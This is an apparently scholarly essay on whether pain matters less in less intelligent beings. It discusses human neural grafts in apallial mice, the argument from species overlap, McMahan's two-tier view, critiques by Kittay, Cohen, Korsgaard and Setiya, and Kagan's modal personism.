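Lavazza worries mainly about what happens in the laboratory while nobody knows the answer. A graft that grows for months might increase an animal's suffering, produce unfamiliar kinds of experience that nobody knows how to interpret, or leave the animal able to suffer but unable to express it in the familiar ways. In any of these cases, staff who relied on the usual signs could underestimate the harm.

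The last possibility is the most serious for this subject, and some evidence suggests it could happen. Researchers often judge a mouse's pain by its face, using a scale that scores features such as narrowed eyes and flattened ears. Dale Langford and colleagues introduced the scale in *Coding of facial expressions of pain in the laboratory mouse* (2010). When they damaged part of the insula, a region of cortex, mice in pain stopped grimacing but kept writhing. The damage may have made the pain less unpleasant or only removed the expression, so a calm face is poor evidence that a mouse lacking most of its cortex is comfortable.

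In a commentary that Lavazza discusses, Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth point out that the grafted mice spent less time in the centre of a darkened chamber than either of the other groups, and stood on their hind legs less often than the controls. Researchers conventionally read both as possible signs of anxiety, since a frightened mouse tends to keep to the walls and explore less. Standing up also takes balance, so poor coordination might partly explain why the grafted mice did it less. The missing cortex alone can't explain why they spent less time in the centre, because the ungrafted apallial mice lacked the same tissue. That result also doesn't fit well with the idea that the graft simply makes an apallial mouse more normal, because the grafted mice were further from normal on this measure than the ungrafted ones. These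 findings don't show that the grafted mice were consciously distressed, but they are a good reason to investigate further.

Farahany and Seth propose that laboratories check the welfare of such animals at intervals fixed in advance. If the familiar signs of welfare become unreliable, the oversight committee should be able to change, pause or stop the experiment. Lavazza agrees, and adds that a single judgement at the start is not enough because the animal's capacity to feel may change as the graft matures. Birch and Browning (2020), in *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, start from a similar idea in animal welfare regulation, that uncertainty about whether an animal is sentient should not be a reason to leave it unprotected.

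### The safeguards

The study had more oversight than most experiments on mice. Cara (2026), in *Scientists Grew More Human Brain Tissue in a Mouse Than Ever Before*, quotes Pașca as saying that a group of experts advised on the plans, and that the university then set up an external committee of ethicists, legal scholars, patient advocates and neuroscientists, which monitored the experiments for several years. Farahany was an unpaid member of an external ethics board for the work. Stanford's stem-cell and animal-care committees also reviewed it. The researchers gave the mice extra food, weaned them late, and used anaesthesia and pain relief. They call for further ethical advice before anyone lets the grafts mature longer or tries the method in primates.

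The researchers also ended the experiments when the human cells were about six months old. Farahany told NPR that they wanted to stop before the human tissue could form a connection that some scientists treat as a hallmark of consciousness in human development. She agrees with the choice but wonders whether an animal on its way to becoming conscious already has interests that count.

The six-month limit guards against the human tissue becoming conscious, but it doesn't protect a mouse that was conscious before the transplant. If the brainstem is enough for feeling, the apallial mice could suffer from early in life, whatever the age of the graft. The extra food and painkillers address that risk more than the limit does.

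Lavazza reports that the researchers killed most of the littermates with an intact cortex so that the apallial pups would face less competition for resources. Lavazza argues that any assessment of the experiment should include these deaths as well as the creation of the apallial condition.

### An apallial mouse and an ordinary mouse

Suppose an ordinary mouse and an apallial mouse have the same operation, and a laboratory has only enough painkiller for one. Say the ordinary mouse's pain has a value of −10. Nobody knows the value for the apallial mouse, but it could be −10, if its pain is just as bad, or −5, if losing the cortex has halved it.

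On a sentience-based account, the two mice have an equal claim to the painkiller if they feel the same amount of pain, whatever their scores in the Y-maze. If the apallial mouse feels half as much pain as the ordinary mouse, the ordinary mouse should get the painkiller.

Intelligence-based accounts differ on how to weigh the two kinds of mice. One version sets a single threshold, with persons above it and all other animals below. Neither an ordinary mouse nor an apallial one is a person, so both get the same low weight, and the choice between them is the same as on the sentience-based account. On a graded version, every loss of cognition lowers the weight a little. The table uses McMahan's illustrative weight of 0.1 for animals, and an invented weight of 0.06 for the apallial mouse on the graded version.

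| Account | Ordinary mouse | Apallial mouse, same pain | Apallial mouse, half the pain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentience-based | −10 | −10 | −5 |
| Intelligence-based, single threshold | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Intelligence-based, graded | −1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

Only the graded version gives a reason to favour the ordinary mouse when the pains are equal. It also has the odd implication that a scientist could make a painful experiment less bad by first breeding mice without a cortex, even if they felt just as much pain. If a human graft then improved their working memory, the same pain would become worse again. It is hard to see why a mouse's burned paw should matter more because the mouse is better at remembering which arm of a maze it just left.

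A defender of the graded view can reply that the two mice differ only slightly in cognition, so their moral weight should differ only slightly too. Kagan suggests in *How to Count Animals* (2019) that in practice morality might recognise only a few broad levels of status, and both mice would probably be on the same level. That removes the odd result for mice, but it doesn't help with the engineered human, whose cognition differs far more from a typical adult's than one mouse's does from another's.

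Killing an animal raises a different question from causing it pain. On McMahan's account of death, the intact littermates probably had more to lose than the apallial pups that survived, because the littermates had better memories. Their deaths may therefore have been among the larger harms in the experiment, whichever account of pain is right.

The choice about the painkiller depends mostly on what the apallial mouse feels. Until someone finds out, a laboratory that gives it less pain relief because it has less cortex risks leaving it in pain. The same uncertainty affects proposals to reduce farm animals' suffering by engineering their brains, since an animal without much cortex may still be distressed after it stops showing signs of it.

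## Adults born with severe cognitive impairment

On a graded intelligence-based account, an apallial mouse's pain counts for slightly less than an ordinary mouse's, and few people will object to that. The same account implies that a burn counts for less when the patient is an adult with severe intellectual disability, which almost everyone finds unacceptable. Since the 1970s, philosophers have used this reaction to argue that people treat animals far worse than they can justify.

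The comparison dates back to at least 1789, when Jeremy Bentham pointed out, in a passage quoted in *Study Guide: Peter Singer's Animal Liberation*, that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. Modern writers mostly use adults whose impairment dates from birth, and McMahan (2009) explains why in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*. A baby will probably become rational, and a person with dementia once was, so anyone who thinks that past or future abilities matter can distinguish both from a pig. They can't do this with humans who have never had greater mental abilities than certain animals and never will. Babies are also a weak example because, as Francis and Norman (1978) objected in *Some animals are more equal than others*, a child's abilities clearly exceed any animal's after the first two years or so.

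### The argument in steps

The argument from species overlap runs roughly as follows.

1. People justify certain ways of treating animals, such as lethal experiments, by naming a mental ability that the animals lack.
2. For every ability that anyone is likely to name, some humans lack it too, or have no more of it than some animals do.
3. If lacking the ability makes the treatment acceptable for an animal, it makes the same treatment acceptable for a human who lacks it, unless the two differ in some other way that matters morally.
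4. They do not differ in any other way that matters morally. In particular, species does not matter in itself.
5. So the treatment is acceptable for both or for neither.

McMahan gives the example of organ transplants. Most people think it would be acceptable for surgeons to kill an adult chimpanzee if its organs would save a human life, but nobody suggests killing a human whose mental abilities are lower than the chimpanzee's, even to save several lives.

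The premises leave open which belief should change. Someone who is sure that the human must not be killed can conclude that the chimpanzee must not be either, while someone who is sure that the chimpanzee may be killed could conclude that the human may be too. R. G. Frey, a philosopher who defended some animal experiments, was one of the few to accept, with evident reluctance, that the same reasoning would permit experiments on some humans. McMahan would revise both beliefs, the one about animals much more. His reason for not revising only the belief about animals is the case of babies with anencephaly, who are born without cerebral hemispheres and, he assumes, without any capacity for consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that if killing such a baby is seriously wrong, killing an animal that could never be conscious must be too, and he finds that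 conclusion absurd.

### Singer and Regan

Peter Singer made the argument famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He relies on the principle of equal consideration of interests, which requires giving similar interests the same weight, whoever has them. On Singer's view, the racist's deepest mistake is moral rather than factual, because even if one race were less intelligent than another, its members' pain would count just as much. He treats equality as a rule about how to weigh interests, and he thinks a being needs only sentience to have interests.

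Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the idea of equality*, replies that intelligence matters because moral responsibility depends on it. This explains why people blame a thief and not a fox, but not why a burn should matter less in a being that nobody can blame. An adult with severe intellectual disability may be no more responsible than the fox.

Singer's principle protects against pain better than against death, because a being with plans for next year has a stronger interest in living than one without them. Singer (2009), in *Speciesism and moral status*, accepts this and proposes replacing the belief that all human lives have equal value with a graduated view that covers both humans and animals.

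Tom Regan, in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), starts from the same overlap but rejects the weighing. He thinks every "subject of a life" has equal inherent value. To qualify, a being needs beliefs, desires, memory, some sense of its own future, and a welfare that matters to it whether or not it is useful to others. Normal mammals over a year old and most humans with intellectual disabilities qualify.

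Suppose a painful experiment on one orphaned adult with severe intellectual disability would spare a thousand people the same pain. If nothing else were at stake, Singer's principle would favour the experiment, whatever the adult's intelligence. Regan would forbid it because the adult has a right not to be used merely as a means to other people's welfare, and he would forbid the same experiment on a dog. Singer counts any human who can suffer, but Regan is certain only about those who are subjects of a life. A human with a cow's mind would be one, but a human with an insect's mind might not be, since they might have no sense of their future. Regan leaves that human's status unclear because he says that being a subject of a life is enough for inherent value but may not be necessary.

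Regan's equality also has limits. He imagines an overloaded lifeboat carrying four humans and a dog, and thinks the dog should be thrown overboard because death would deprive it of fewer opportunities. By that reasoning, a human with only a dog's opportunities would seem to have no stronger claim to stay aboard than the dog. So the two philosophers who did most to equate human and animal suffering both treat death as a smaller loss to a being with less in its future.

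### From real people to engineered ones

Defenders of the argument often end up discussing beings that don't exist. Typically, someone says that farming pigs is acceptable because pigs aren't intelligent enough, and the defender asks whether it would be acceptable to farm human babies, who are less intelligent than pigs. The other person says no, because babies grow up. The defender then supposes that the farmer kills the babies before their second birthday, and the other person replies that they would have grown up if left alone. So the defender supposes that engineers alter the babies before birth so that a disease will kill them by the age of two anyway.

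Each step removes a difference between the baby and the pig. If farming the baby still seems wrong, the difference just removed can't have been the whole reason. Scientists reason this way when they change one variable and hold the others fixed. Anyone who says that animals may be farmed because they lack some ability should be willing to say what that implies for a human who lacks it.

But in the last step, engineers gave the babies the disease, so it is still true that the babies would have grown up if people had left them alone. The defender has moved the mistreatment earlier without removing it, and some of the reader's horror may be about what the engineers did. In a cleaner version, the disease would come from a chance mutation, or the parents would pick an embryo that already carried it. In the embryo case, the non-identity problem would make it hard to say that the parents had harmed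 the child, so any remaining objection would have to be about what the farmer does.

Adults born with severe cognitive impairment are a fairly clean test case because in most of them nobody caused the impairment, and they won't grow out of it. Philosophers also use engineered humans, mainly because critics deny that real people are as limited as the argument requires, and because a designer could set a being's intelligence and its capacity for pain separately. But nobody has met such a being, so people's reactions to it are less reliable than their reactions to a real person with an impairment. Engineering a baby so that it will never develop normal intelligence also doesn't answer Kagan, who appeals to what a being could have been, or Matthew Liao, who appeals to its genes.

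The method therefore seems fair, as long as we check each altered case for new wrongs. But it works by elimination, so it can show that a particular excuse for hurting pigs is a bad one without giving any positive reason to care about their pain. If every human were more intelligent than every animal, the argument would have no real examples, even though pigs would feel the same pain they feel now.

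### McMahan's two tiers

McMahan accepts the argument but draws different conclusions about pain and killing. He sets out a two-tiered position at length in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) and more briefly in *Animals* (2003). Persons, in the technical sense, are owed respect. They can reason about their own lives, so each has authority over whether and how that life continues, and a murderer usurps that authority. All persons have it equally, which explains why murdering a 50-year-old is as wrong as murdering a 30-year-old, though the younger victim loses far more. Other sentient beings have no such authority, and only their interests constrain what others may do to them. Killing them is wrong to the extent that it deprives them of a good future, so killing a dog is worse than killing a frog.

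The division hardly affects how much pain matters. McMahan writes that suffering of a given intensity and duration is "equally bad, or almost equally bad, wherever it occurs". On this view, torturing a squirrel is nearly as wrong as causing a person the same agony, while killing a squirrel is much less wrong than killing a person. He later weakened this view slightly, holding that an animal's suffering matters somewhat less than a person's, but not much less.

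On this view, an adult whose abilities fall below the threshold of personhood has nearly full protection against pain but weaker protection against death. A researcher who wanted to test a burn treatment would have almost as strong a reason not to burn this adult as not to burn anyone else. A surgeon who wanted to kill the adult painlessly for organs would face an objection based on the adult's interests, but not the further objection that applies to killing persons. *Animals* also denies that animals have the protection persons have against being sacrificed for the greater good. If the adult is protected only by interests, the adult should lack that protection too.

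McMahan limits this conclusion by appealing to relationships. Nearly every person with severe intellectual disability is somebody's child, and other people must respect the parents' love and commitment. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this protection depends on having living relatives who care. An orphan loses most of it, as one of McMahan's own examples shows. To test experimenters' sincerity, he asks whether they think their work is important enough to justify using an orphaned baby with severe impairment instead of an animal with equal or higher abilities. He expects the question to expose bad experiments.

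The threshold is also hard to locate. McMahan acknowledges in his 2021 essay that children develop the relevant abilities gradually, as the human species did, with no particular point at which anyone became a person. If status instead rose smoothly with ability, it would vary even among people with no impairment, which conflicts with ordinary ideas of equality. He leaves this unresolved. The problem matters much less for pain than for killing, because on his view pain matters nearly as much below the threshold as above it.

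In 2008 McMahan and Singer defended their views at a conference on cognitive disability. *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008), a critical account by someone who was there, describes the setting as largely hostile. McMahan (2009) recalls being asked what writing about these people could accomplish, apart from promoting an "ethics of exclusion". He grants that the question of their status is painful for families and could lead to worse treatment. He replies that the philosophers who introduced the comparison assumed the equality of disabled people and used it to criticise the treatment of animals. He adds that campaigners for disabled people should, to be consistent, become vegetarians. That is a reasonable account of how the argument began, but it doesn't describe his own conclusion about killing, which rejects part of that equality.

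### Kittay on real people and their relationships

Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe intellectual disability and does not speak, thinks that philosophers often don't know the people they describe. McMahan wrote in a 1996 article that people with profound impairments are incapable of deep relationships and aesthetic pleasure. Kittay responds by describing Sesha's love of music and her affection for the people close to her. She asks philosophers to learn about the people they use as examples and to be honest about what they don't know.

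She also doubts that anyone can be certain that a particular human being has only the mental capacities of an animal. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, replies that such humans very probably exist. Some babies are born with no capacity for consciousness, while most grow up to be persons, and it would be surprising if brain development never stopped anywhere in between.

McMahan can be right that the category has members even if Kittay is right to doubt that anyone can tell who they are. Kittay's point matters more for how people are treated. Families and professionals report that the longer they spend with someone who at first seemed unresponsive, the more wishes and moods they can recognise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore suggests presuming full moral status for every human, perhaps with no exceptions. Wrongly denying someone that status would be terrible, and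 people treated as capable of responding often become more responsive. The entry admits that this may look grudging, because perfect tests would remove much of the reason for the presumption. But no such tests exist, and the presumption is a good rule for hospitals and governments.

Kittay also argues that moral status depends partly on relationships. McMahan thinks it depends only on an individual's intrinsic properties, such as the capacity to reason. For Kittay, every human is "some mother's child", someone whose survival depended on another person's care. In her view, a parent of a disabled child asks other people to recognise the child as somebody who matters, whereas a dog owner might ask them only to indulge a private attachment.

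McMahan challenges relational views by imagining intelligent, morally sensitive Martians who have no ties to any human. If people with severe intellectual disability are owed more than comparable animals only because of their relation to other humans, the Martians could treat them as humans now treat animals, except for what they owed the families. Most people think that would be monstrous. If it would be, something about the disabled people themselves forbids it, and McMahan argues that comparable animals have that feature too. The test seems decisive about pain, because the obvious reason a Martian shouldn't burn someone is that it hurts. It is less decisive about killing, because Kittay could say that a Martian who saw how humans are born and cared for would have learned something morally important about each of them.

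### Belonging to a rational kind

Carl Cohen gave a different argument for protecting every human. In a 1986 defense of animal research, he argued that humans whose disabilities prevent them from acting as moral agents still belong to the moral community, because "the issue is one of kind". In his view, humans belong to a kind that is rational by nature, and animals do not. Unlike an appeal to family ties, this argument would also give moral agents of other species duties to these humans.

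McMahan asks why the nature of some individuals should settle how others may be treated. He imagines that the doctrine of original sin is true and that all humans deserve hell unless Jesus saves them. God happens to create one woman without original sin, and she lives where nobody has heard of Jesus. If individuals have the status that is normal for their kind, she deserves hell like everyone else. But a just God would surely judge her by what she is like, not by her kind. Cohen's defenders can reply that punishment, unlike protection, has to depend on what the individual is like. That distinguishes the two cases, but they must then explain why membership in a kind can raise people's standing and never lower it.

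Genetic engineering creates a harder problem for Cohen. In *Animals*, McMahan describes a series of animals ranging from a chimpanzee with one human gene to an otherwise human creature with one chimpanzee gene. He then compares two possible beings. One has 99.9% human genes, but its brain genes come from a chimpanzee, so it has a chimpanzee's mind. The other has 99.9% chimpanzee genes and a human mind. If moral status depends on species, and species depends on the whole genome, the being with the chimpanzee's mind has the higher status. McMahan thinks this is highly implausible, and it is hard to disagree. Cohen could reply that a being with a human mind belongs to a rational kind whatever its body is made of. But then its own mental abilities would determine its kind, and by the same reasoning a human engineered to have a cow's mind could lose its place in the rational kind.

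The appeal to kind also gives full moral status to a baby with anencephaly and, on most readings, to a foetus, which is more than many of its supporters want. Cohen's argument is therefore hard to reconcile with defences of abortion that rely on the foetus's limited mind.

Christine Korsgaard argues in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that the comparison between these adults and animals treats a living thing as a collection of removable properties. On that picture, a dog is alive, sentient, emotional and intelligent, a human is all of these and also rational, and a human without rationality is more or less a dog. In her view, however, a dog's instincts, senses and desires work together and equip it to live as a dog. A human without reason lacks what organises a human life, and has no canine instincts to use instead. Korsgaard thinks such a human is still a rational being, but one whose reason can't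 function properly. She also condemns the way people use animals, on other grounds.

Her description is more accurate than the subtraction picture, and the difference matters for the engineered human. A cow's intelligence suits a cow's body and life in a herd. A human body needs clothes, prepared food and years of care, so a human with a cow's intelligence might be helpless and often frightened. But the argument from species overlap is only that if a dog's inability to reason excuses an experiment on it, the same excuse covers a human who can't reason. The human and the dog don't have to be alike overall. How reason fits into the rest of a human life doesn't affect that argument or how much pain a burn causes.

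### Being human as a reason in itself

Setiya (2019) rejects the fourth premise in *Humanism*. He argues that being human is itself ethically relevant, and that it gives us reasons to care about humans that don't apply to other animals and gives humans rights against us that other animals lack. On this view, people born with severe cognitive disabilities have equal worth.

The obvious objection to favoring humans because they are human is that this is like racism, with species in place of race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply from Bernard Williams and others with related views. They argue that racists seldom appeal to race alone and usually add claims about intelligence or character, whereas "But he's a human being" strikes almost everyone as a reason that needs no support, and people use it against racism. This shows that the two attitudes work differently in practice,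 but not that the appeal to humanity is justified, since almost everyone who accepts it is human and benefits from it.

Humanists also have to say who is human, and some of them use the word to mean more than a biological category. Cora Diamond argues that people learn what a human being is partly by learning that humans have names and are not for eating. This leaves it unclear whether an early embryo, a bodyoid or the creatures in the middle of McMahan's genetic series count as human.

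In the case of the burned forearms, though, Setiya's position clearly implies that the nurse has no reason to prefer the patient with typical intelligence, because the engineered patient is also human. A cow with an equally painful burn could have lower priority than both. Cohen could say much the same. Both philosophers reject the argument from species overlap, but they protect the engineered human by treating the individual's intelligence as irrelevant, so neither supports the view that the same pain matters less in a less intelligent human.

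### Whether equality is more certain than any argument

Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas (2016) borrow an argument from G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his hands. Moore was surer that he had hands than he was of any premise in the sceptics' arguments, so he concluded that one of those premises must be false. Curtis and Vehmas hold that we are likewise surer that all humans are morally equal, and superior to other animals, than we are of any argument against this. On this reasoning, anyone who finds McMahan's conclusions incredible may reject them without first finding the mistake in his argument.

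Singer thinks such convictions carry no presumptive weight. McMahan gives them some weight but thinks they are open to criticism, particularly when they conflict with other firm convictions. History offers some support for the critics, because many slaveholders were certain that their slaves were not their equals. Still, everyone in this debate relies on some convictions. McMahan's example of the Martians, for instance, is persuasive only to readers who are already sure that disabled people have a claim on strangers.

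A better reply is that Curtis and Vehmas combine two beliefs that are not equally certain. Most people would give up almost any theory before accepting that a disabled woman's agony matters less than their own, but far fewer are as sure that a pig's equal agony matters less than hers. The argument from species overlap challenges holding both beliefs together, and someone who follows Moore's advice to keep the more certain one will revise the belief about the pig.

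## Injured humans and engineered humans: does lost potential matter?

The argument from species overlap mostly leaves out what a being used to be or might have become, though these facts may matter morally. If they do, two people with the same mental capacities and the same burn could have different claims to a nurse's care because of how each came to have those capacities.

Suppose three adults each have roughly the intelligence of a cow and a burned forearm. The first was a schoolteacher until she was forty, when a car crash destroyed much of her brain. She remembers nothing of her earlier life. The second had a stroke in the womb. His genes are ordinary, and without the stroke he would have learned to reason like anyone else. Engineers designed the third adult's genome, before any embryo existed, so that her brain could never support higher cognition. All three want the pain to stop, and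 each burn has a value of −10.

### What the teacher lost

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, describes a case very like the teacher's. A brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies their remaining desires. Most people would call this a terrible misfortune, above all for the injured person. Yet the person doesn't mind, and nobody felt sorry for them when they were in the same condition, apart from their size, at three months old.

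Nagel argues that an intelligent adult reduced to the mental condition of a contented infant is unfortunate, even though a contented infant is not. We can recognise some misfortunes only if we know a person's history and what their life could otherwise have been. For example, someone betrayed by their friends is unfortunate even if they never find out. Nagel also mentions a doubt that the intelligent adult still exists after such an injury. If the teacher no longer exists, the patient with the burn is a new person who has lost nothing.

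None of this makes the burn itself worse. Nagel accepts that some simple goods and evils, including some pleasures and pains, depend only on a person's condition at the time. A burn seems to be one of these. The teacher has suffered two harms, the loss of her mind and the burn, and a nurse who treats the burn does nothing about the loss.

The teacher's history might still give her a stronger claim to the painkiller. On what the philosopher Derek Parfit calls the Priority View, helping people matters more the worse off they are. If one of the three patients is worse off than the others, the nurse should treat that patient first, even though the burns are equal. But who is worst off depends on how we compare them. The teacher had forty good years, so she is the best off if we add up the welfare in each whole life, although she may be the worst off if we compare each patient's condition with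 what it might have been.

### Whether the other two are unfortunate

McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), asks whether someone born with severe cognitive impairment is badly off. (Kittay disputes this article's remarks about deep relationships.) He distinguishes a being's level of welfare from its "fortune", meaning how well its life is going by some appropriate standard. A healthy dog has less welfare than a typical human, but hardly anyone thinks the dog is unfortunate.

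Most people would say that the appropriate standard for judging whether a being is unfortunate depends on its species. On what McMahan calls the Species Norm Account, a being is unfortunate if its welfare falls well below the levels that the mental abilities typical of its species make possible. All three patients would then be unfortunate, but a cow with the same mind would not be.

McMahan tests this by imagining a chimpanzee that engineers have given the mind of a ten-year-old child. After some years, brain damage reduces this "Superchimp" to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. It now meets the norm for its species, so the Species Norm Account implies that it is no more unfortunate than its companions. But like the teacher, it has lost a great deal, and it seems unfortunate for that reason.

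If Superchimps passed on their intelligence and bred until they outnumbered ordinary chimpanzees, the norm for the species would rise. Every ordinary chimpanzee would then count as unfortunate, although nothing in its life had changed. A defender of the account could reply that Superchimps are a new species. But then humans with an equally large heritable impairment would be a new species too, and the account would no longer imply that those humans are unfortunate.

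McMahan therefore looks for a standard in the individual's own life. He compares Bertrand Russell after an imagined stroke with an adult who has had an equally severe impairment from birth. Both have about as much welfare as a contented dog, but Russell seems far more unfortunate. McMahan tentatively settles on the Native Potential Account, which compares a being's welfare with the welfare possible with the highest abilities it has ever had or had the native potential to develop. By this standard the teacher is very unfortunate. So is the man who had the stroke, provided he already existed when it happened. The engineered woman is not unfortunate for having a simple mind, because she never had the potential for any other.

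McMahan raises four objections to his own account and admits that he can't answer them all. One concerns two infants who will never develop beyond their present mental state, one because of brain damage and the other because it never had the potential. The account implies that only the infant with brain damage is unfortunate, which seems arbitrary. McMahan replies that if doctors could either repair the damaged brain or enlarge the other one, the repair would seem more important. Perhaps it would, but that choice is about which infant should get a better mind. If both infants had an earache and there was only one dose of painkiller, brain damage would be a poor reason to treat one of them first.

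Another objection is that nobody can say exactly where native potential ends. If eye transplants were routine, people would say that someone born with defective eyes had the potential to see. A drug that supplies a chemical missing from the brain seems to bring out abilities that were already there. Growing new brain tissue seems more like adding abilities from outside, but McMahan can't find a principled line between the two. If added abilities count, the engineered woman, and perhaps even a dog, will gain the potential for a typical mind as soon as somebody invents the treatment.

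In his 2009 essay, McMahan argues that even an injury before birth frustrates only weak interests when it prevents higher cognition from developing. As in his account of death, an individual with weak psychological connections to its later self has only a weak interest in its future, so a foetus has little present interest in the abilities of the adult it would become. The impaired adult also has only a weak interest in those abilities, because gaining them would change the adult's psychology greatly. The reason not to impair a foetus in this way for its own sake is therefore weaker than almost everyone thinks, a conclusion McMahan finds highly counterintuitive. He suggests that the strong reason against doing so is impersonal, because it is better for a life with typical abilities to be lived than a life without them, whoever lives it.

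McMahan concludes in the 1996 article that justice does not require special compensation for people impaired from birth, but he doesn't conclude that their pain matters less. He suggests that people might keep their present beliefs about causing pain to these humans and greatly revise their beliefs about causing pain to animals.

### Kagan's modal persons

Kagan thinks that lost possibilities affect how much a being's interests count. His view, modal personism, can be set out in five steps.

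1. Persons count for more than other beings, whatever their species. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a report on a lecture Kagan gave, repeats his example of Superman, who is not human but whom nobody thinks matters less.
2. Some humans are not persons and never will be, yet most people think they count for more than animals with similar abilities.
3. Humans belong to a species whose typical adults are persons. So a human who is not a person usually could have been one, if development had gone differently or an accident had not happened. A cow could not.
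4. The fact that a being could have been a person raises its moral status.
5. So if two beings have the same abilities and neither is a person, the one that could have been a person counts for more.

Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, calls a being that could have been a person a "modal person", because philosophers call facts about what is possible "modal" facts. He argues that most people believe being a modal person raises a being's moral status, and that they are therefore not really speciesists. He says he is not confident that anyone can adequately defend this view.

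Modal personhood comes in degrees. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, explains the degrees with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. A being is a stronger modal person the more closely our world resembles one in which it is a person. The teacher would still be a person if her car had braked a second earlier, and the man would be one if a blood vessel had stayed open, so both are strong modal persons. For illustration, suppose a cow's moral weight is 0.1 and strong modal personhood adds 0.5. The teacher's and the man's burns then each count as −10 × 0.6 = −6, while a cow's equally painful burn counts as −1.

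The engineered woman is a harder case. Kagan considers a human who lacks, from conception, the genes for a brain that could support personhood. He also supposes that different genes would have produced a different individual, so this human could not have been a person. McMahan's *On 'Modal Personism'* (2015) reports Kagan's intuition that this human's status would be no higher than that of an animal with similar abilities. If the engineered woman is like this human, her burn counts as −1.

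In *How to Count Animals*, Kagan doubts that a small change to someone's genes would have produced somebody else, so on his view someone with an ordinary genetic disorder is still a strong modal person. But a genome designed throughout for a simple mind differs from an ordinary one by more than a small change, and it is hard to say which person the engineered woman could have been.

Her status therefore seems to depend on the engineers' method. If they had switched off one gene in an ordinary embryo, she would otherwise have become a person, so her burn would count as −6. Because they designed her whole genome in advance, it may count as only −1, even though the two burns would feel exactly the same. It is hard to believe that her pain matters less because the engineers designed the whole genome instead of changing one gene.

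### Objections to counting what might have been

Modal personism may not protect the man who had the stroke either. McMahan believes that each of us is essentially a conscious mind, so none of us existed before our brain could support consciousness. If the stroke came before that point, the man began to exist only after the stroke, with a brain that could never have made him a person. His body could have supported a person, but that person would have been somebody else. McMahan thinks this is true of most people with severe cognitive impairment, so on his view there are comparatively few modal persons. His view is controversial. Anyone who thinks that a human being is simply a living organism can say that the man existed before the stroke and could have been a person.

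Another problem is that Kagan's original definition leaves out beings that can still become persons. By that definition, a healthy newborn is not a modal person, but a baby born without cerebral hemispheres is one if the defect arose by accident during development. McMahan finds it impossible to believe that the second baby has a higher status than the first. Kagan could include beings that can still become persons, and in his later book he counts potential as well. But a late foetus is arguably closer to being a person than an adult with severe impairment is. If closeness raises status, a late abortion could be more seriously wrong than killing such an adult whose care had become a burden, and most people would reject that conclusion too.

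DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, asks why a mere possibility should affect status. Kagan had pointed out that it can be rational to regret a missed good more when it was close to happening. DeGrazia gives the example of an American football player who misses a field goal, a kick worth three points. Fans feel worse if the ball bounces off the post than if it misses by a long way, but the team gets no points either way. Similarly, the man's family may bitterly regret his stroke without that making his burn matter more.

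The comparison is persuasive, though Kagan could reply that football has fixed rules for scoring, whereas the rules of moral status are in dispute. DeGrazia's other cases don't depend on rules. He imagines two infants without cerebral hemispheres, whom he assumes to be unconscious. One could have been a person if not for an accident in the womb, while the other has a genetic defect and never could have been. Modal personism implies that the first has higher status, although neither will ever be able to feel anything.

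DeGrazia also applies Kagan's reasoning to sentience. Suppose an injury stops a foetal mouse's cerebrum from working before the mouse can feel anything. If beings that could have been persons share some of the status of persons, a mouse that could have been sentient should share some of the status of sentient mice. But no treatment could hurt it, so it is unclear what this status would protect. DeGrazia assumes that the mouse's working brainstem does not make it conscious, which Merker would dispute. But the argument works for any mouse that feels nothing, and engineers could remove more of the brain if necessary.

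DeGrazia and McMahan both argue that dogs might become modal persons, meaning beings that could have been persons. Suppose a genetic treatment makes a dog's brain grow new tissue, so that over several years the dog gains the mind of a person. It would still be the same dog, just as an adult is the same individual as the baby they once were. Once such a treatment existed, any untreated dog could have become a person. That dog might then have a higher status than a human whose genes ruled out personhood.

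Kagan can answer that today's dogs are only very weak modal persons, because a world with such treatments is very unlike ours. But Lloyd imagines a case in which most dogs receive a treatment that makes them somewhat more intelligent, and a dog called Rover misses it because of a mix-up at the vet's. Rover could easily have been cleverer, so on this view his status rises. If possibility does not come in degrees, every untreated dog's status jumps once a certain share of dogs has been treated, which Lloyd finds implausible. If it does come in degrees, their status rises gradually, and a burn on Rover's paw matters a little more each time a neighbour's dog is treated.

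In *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Peter Singer replies that Kagan misunderstands both the case against speciesism and the principle of equal consideration. He adds that defenders of natural law ethics, which bases morality on the nature of a kind of being, have long given more weight to members of species whose typical adults are persons, a view critics have written about extensively. But a natural law theorist would protect the engineered woman because she is human, whereas Kagan's modal personism asks whether she herself could have been a person. Kagan's view therefore avoids some of the objections to Cohen's appeal to kinds, but it may not protect her.

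Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism* (2022), interprets Kagan's criticism of Singer as a dilemma. On one reading, the principle of equal consideration has counterexamples, and on the other, Singer's argument assumes what it is meant to prove. If Kagan is right, Singer needs a better argument against speciesism, but that would not explain why a lost possibility should make a pain matter more.

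### Luck and the hierarchist's dilemma

Kagan hopes somebody will find a reason for modal personism beyond the intuitions that support it, but *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* doubts that anyone will. Lloyd thinks the best candidate is luck. It seems unfair that an accident before birth should deprive the man of the status he would otherwise have had. If his status depends partly on what he could have been, he loses much less of it.

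Lloyd tests this with an example of two poor children. One child's parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before the birth, while the other's family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, so in Kagan's sense of "could have" that child is unluckier. But the first child has no stronger claim to help, since both are equally poor and neither is responsible for it. The case of the three patients is very similar. The man and the engineered woman have the same mind and the same burn, and it is not the woman's fault that she could never have had a typical mind.

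Anyone who argues that bad luck must not greatly lower a being's status also has to explain why good luck may greatly raise it. Lloyd imagines a dog, Romulus, who has the mind of a typical human because of a genetic fluke. Kagan would give Romulus the status of a person, which seems right.

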